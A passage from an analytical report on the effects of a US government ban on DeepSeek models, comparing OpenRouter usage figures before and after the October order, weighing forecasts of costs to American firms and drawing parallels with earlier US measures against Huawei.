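Some American technology companies have organised against a wider ban. In July, 179 founders and companies, represented by the Little Tech Association, asked the White House to preserve access to open-weight models, including foreign ones. They wanted safeguards against specific risks and warned that broad restrictions would leave small companies dependent on a few large suppliers, Beijing Review reports. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, made a similar argument and accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. The signatories benefit financially from cheap models, and OpenAI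 and Anthropic would benefit if Chinese competitors left the market. The DHS order gave the founders most of what they had asked for because it did not restrict private access.

### OpenRouter before and after 19 October

The table compares a week shortly before the ban became public with a week a month after it. The October figures come from *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), and the November figures come from Yicai Global and China.org.cn.

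| Trillions of tokens a week, worldwide | 5–11 October | 16–22 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 172 | 210 | +22% |
| Leading Chinese models | 86.7 | 111.2 | +28% |
| Leading American models | 19.0 | 19.2 | +1% |
| DeepSeek's leading models | 41.0 | 80.5 | +96% |

The Chinese and American rows in November count only the nine most used models on the platform. Chu doesn't say which models the October totals count, but the five Chinese models listed for that month account for almost the whole Chinese total, so the basis was probably similar. These totals also change when a model enters or leaves the top nine. DeepSeek's row is more reliable because it adds up specific models, V4.1-Flash in October and both V4.1-Flash and V4.1-Flash-1017 in November.

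Developers do not seem to have moved from DeepSeek to other Chinese models. Excluding DeepSeek, use of the leading Chinese models fell from about 46 trillion tokens to 31 trillion, though part of that fall may come from changes in the top nine. If the ban had frightened developers away from DeepSeek in particular, they would probably have switched to other Chinese models, which are similarly cheap and which the order does not name.

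Growth in the use of Chinese models on OpenRouter slowed somewhat after the ban. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives 61.2 trillion tokens for Chinese models in the week of 7 to 13 September, out of a total of 127 trillion. From that level, Chinese usage rose by 42 percent in the four weeks to early October and by 28 percent in the next six. But growth slowed across the whole platform, and the Chinese share kept edging up, from 48 percent to 50 and then 53. The ban on DeepSeek in American agencies is therefore unlikely to explain the slowdown.

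The most likely cause of DeepSeek's rise is its new model, V4.1-Flash-1017, which came out on 17 October, two days before the order became public. DeepSeek promised better results with shorter, cheaper answers. In the week to 25 October it went straight to first place on OpenRouter with 33.6 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). By late November it had reached 65 trillion. The price cut of 10 September and the rapid spread of agents, which sent 79 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in November, probably also helped.

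The release and the ban came so close together that the data can't separate their effects. DeepSeek might have grown even faster without the ban. The figures do rule out a worldwide drop in DeepSeek use large enough to outweigh the gains from a popular release.

OpenRouter's worldwide totals don't show whether American companies cut their use of DeepSeek, and the published US-only figures stop in the summer. If Americans had cut their use by a third while developers in India and Brazil doubled theirs, the total could still have risen. OpenRouter can evidently separate American customers, as it did for the July figure, so a US-only series through November would be the most useful single piece of evidence.

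### Higher costs or fewer users

Chinese state media reached almost the opposite conclusion to the experts in The Star. Ma Jihua, the analyst in Zhang's Global Times article, expects the ban to raise American costs and have little effect on the spread of Chinese models. Xiang Ligang, head of a Beijing technology industry association, adds that earlier American restrictions on Chinese apps and hardware damaged America's competitiveness.

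Both forecasts could be right, because Ma is discussing adoption worldwide and the experts in The Star were discussing American firms. The OpenRouter totals fit Ma's forecast so far, but they would look the same whether or not the experts are right.

Ma also accepts much of the case for a chill. He says Washington is trying to raise the compliance costs and political risks of using Chinese models through procurement bans, limits on defence supply chains and congressional investigations. Government sources told Axios much the same in July. Outside federal contracting, the order can raise American companies' costs only if they respond by giving up DeepSeek's cheap models, so anyone who expects large costs for American business should also expect a large chill.

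The extra cost would vary widely among companies that do switch. Lindy's bill could be ten times as high if it returned to Anthropic and prices and usage stayed the same. A company could avoid most of such an increase by moving to another Chinese model, but it might have to move again if Washington widened the ban. It could also choose an American open-weight model such as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which was among OpenRouter's nine most used models in late November.

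### The Huawei precedent

In February 2025 Inside Global Tech likened the concerns about DeepSeek to those behind the federal purchasing rule on Huawei. That rule came from Section 889, which Congress passed in August 2018. Wider measures followed in May 2019, when the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, and in November 2022, when the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new Huawei equipment for sale in the United States.

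The sequence of US measures against Huawei gives DeepSeek's American users a reason to worry, but it doesn't show that the purchasing ban caused the later measures. US officials had distrusted Huawei for years, and private companies were already pulling back from Huawei. AT&T dropped a plan to sell its phones in January 2018, reportedly under political pressure, seven months before Congress passed the ban. That distrust may have led to both the ban and the measures that followed.

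Section 889 was also harsher on contractors than the DeepSeek order is. It covered a contractor's whole business, so contractors had a legal reason to remove Huawei equipment everywhere. Their only reason to remove DeepSeek everywhere is the inconvenience of keeping two systems.

The later steps against Huawei would be harder to repeat against DeepSeek. A phone mast has to be imported, and its owner needs spare parts and software updates, but an American company that has downloaded DeepSeek's weights needs nothing more from DeepSeek. Tom's Hardware notes that companies also retrain and compress these models until it becomes difficult to say whether the result is still the Chinese model or a new American one.

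Even a ban that inspectors could hardly enforce might deter many companies. Listed companies have auditors, insurers and legal departments, few of which would accept the use of an illegal model to save $45,000 a month. Small start-ups and individual programmers would be more likely to risk using one.
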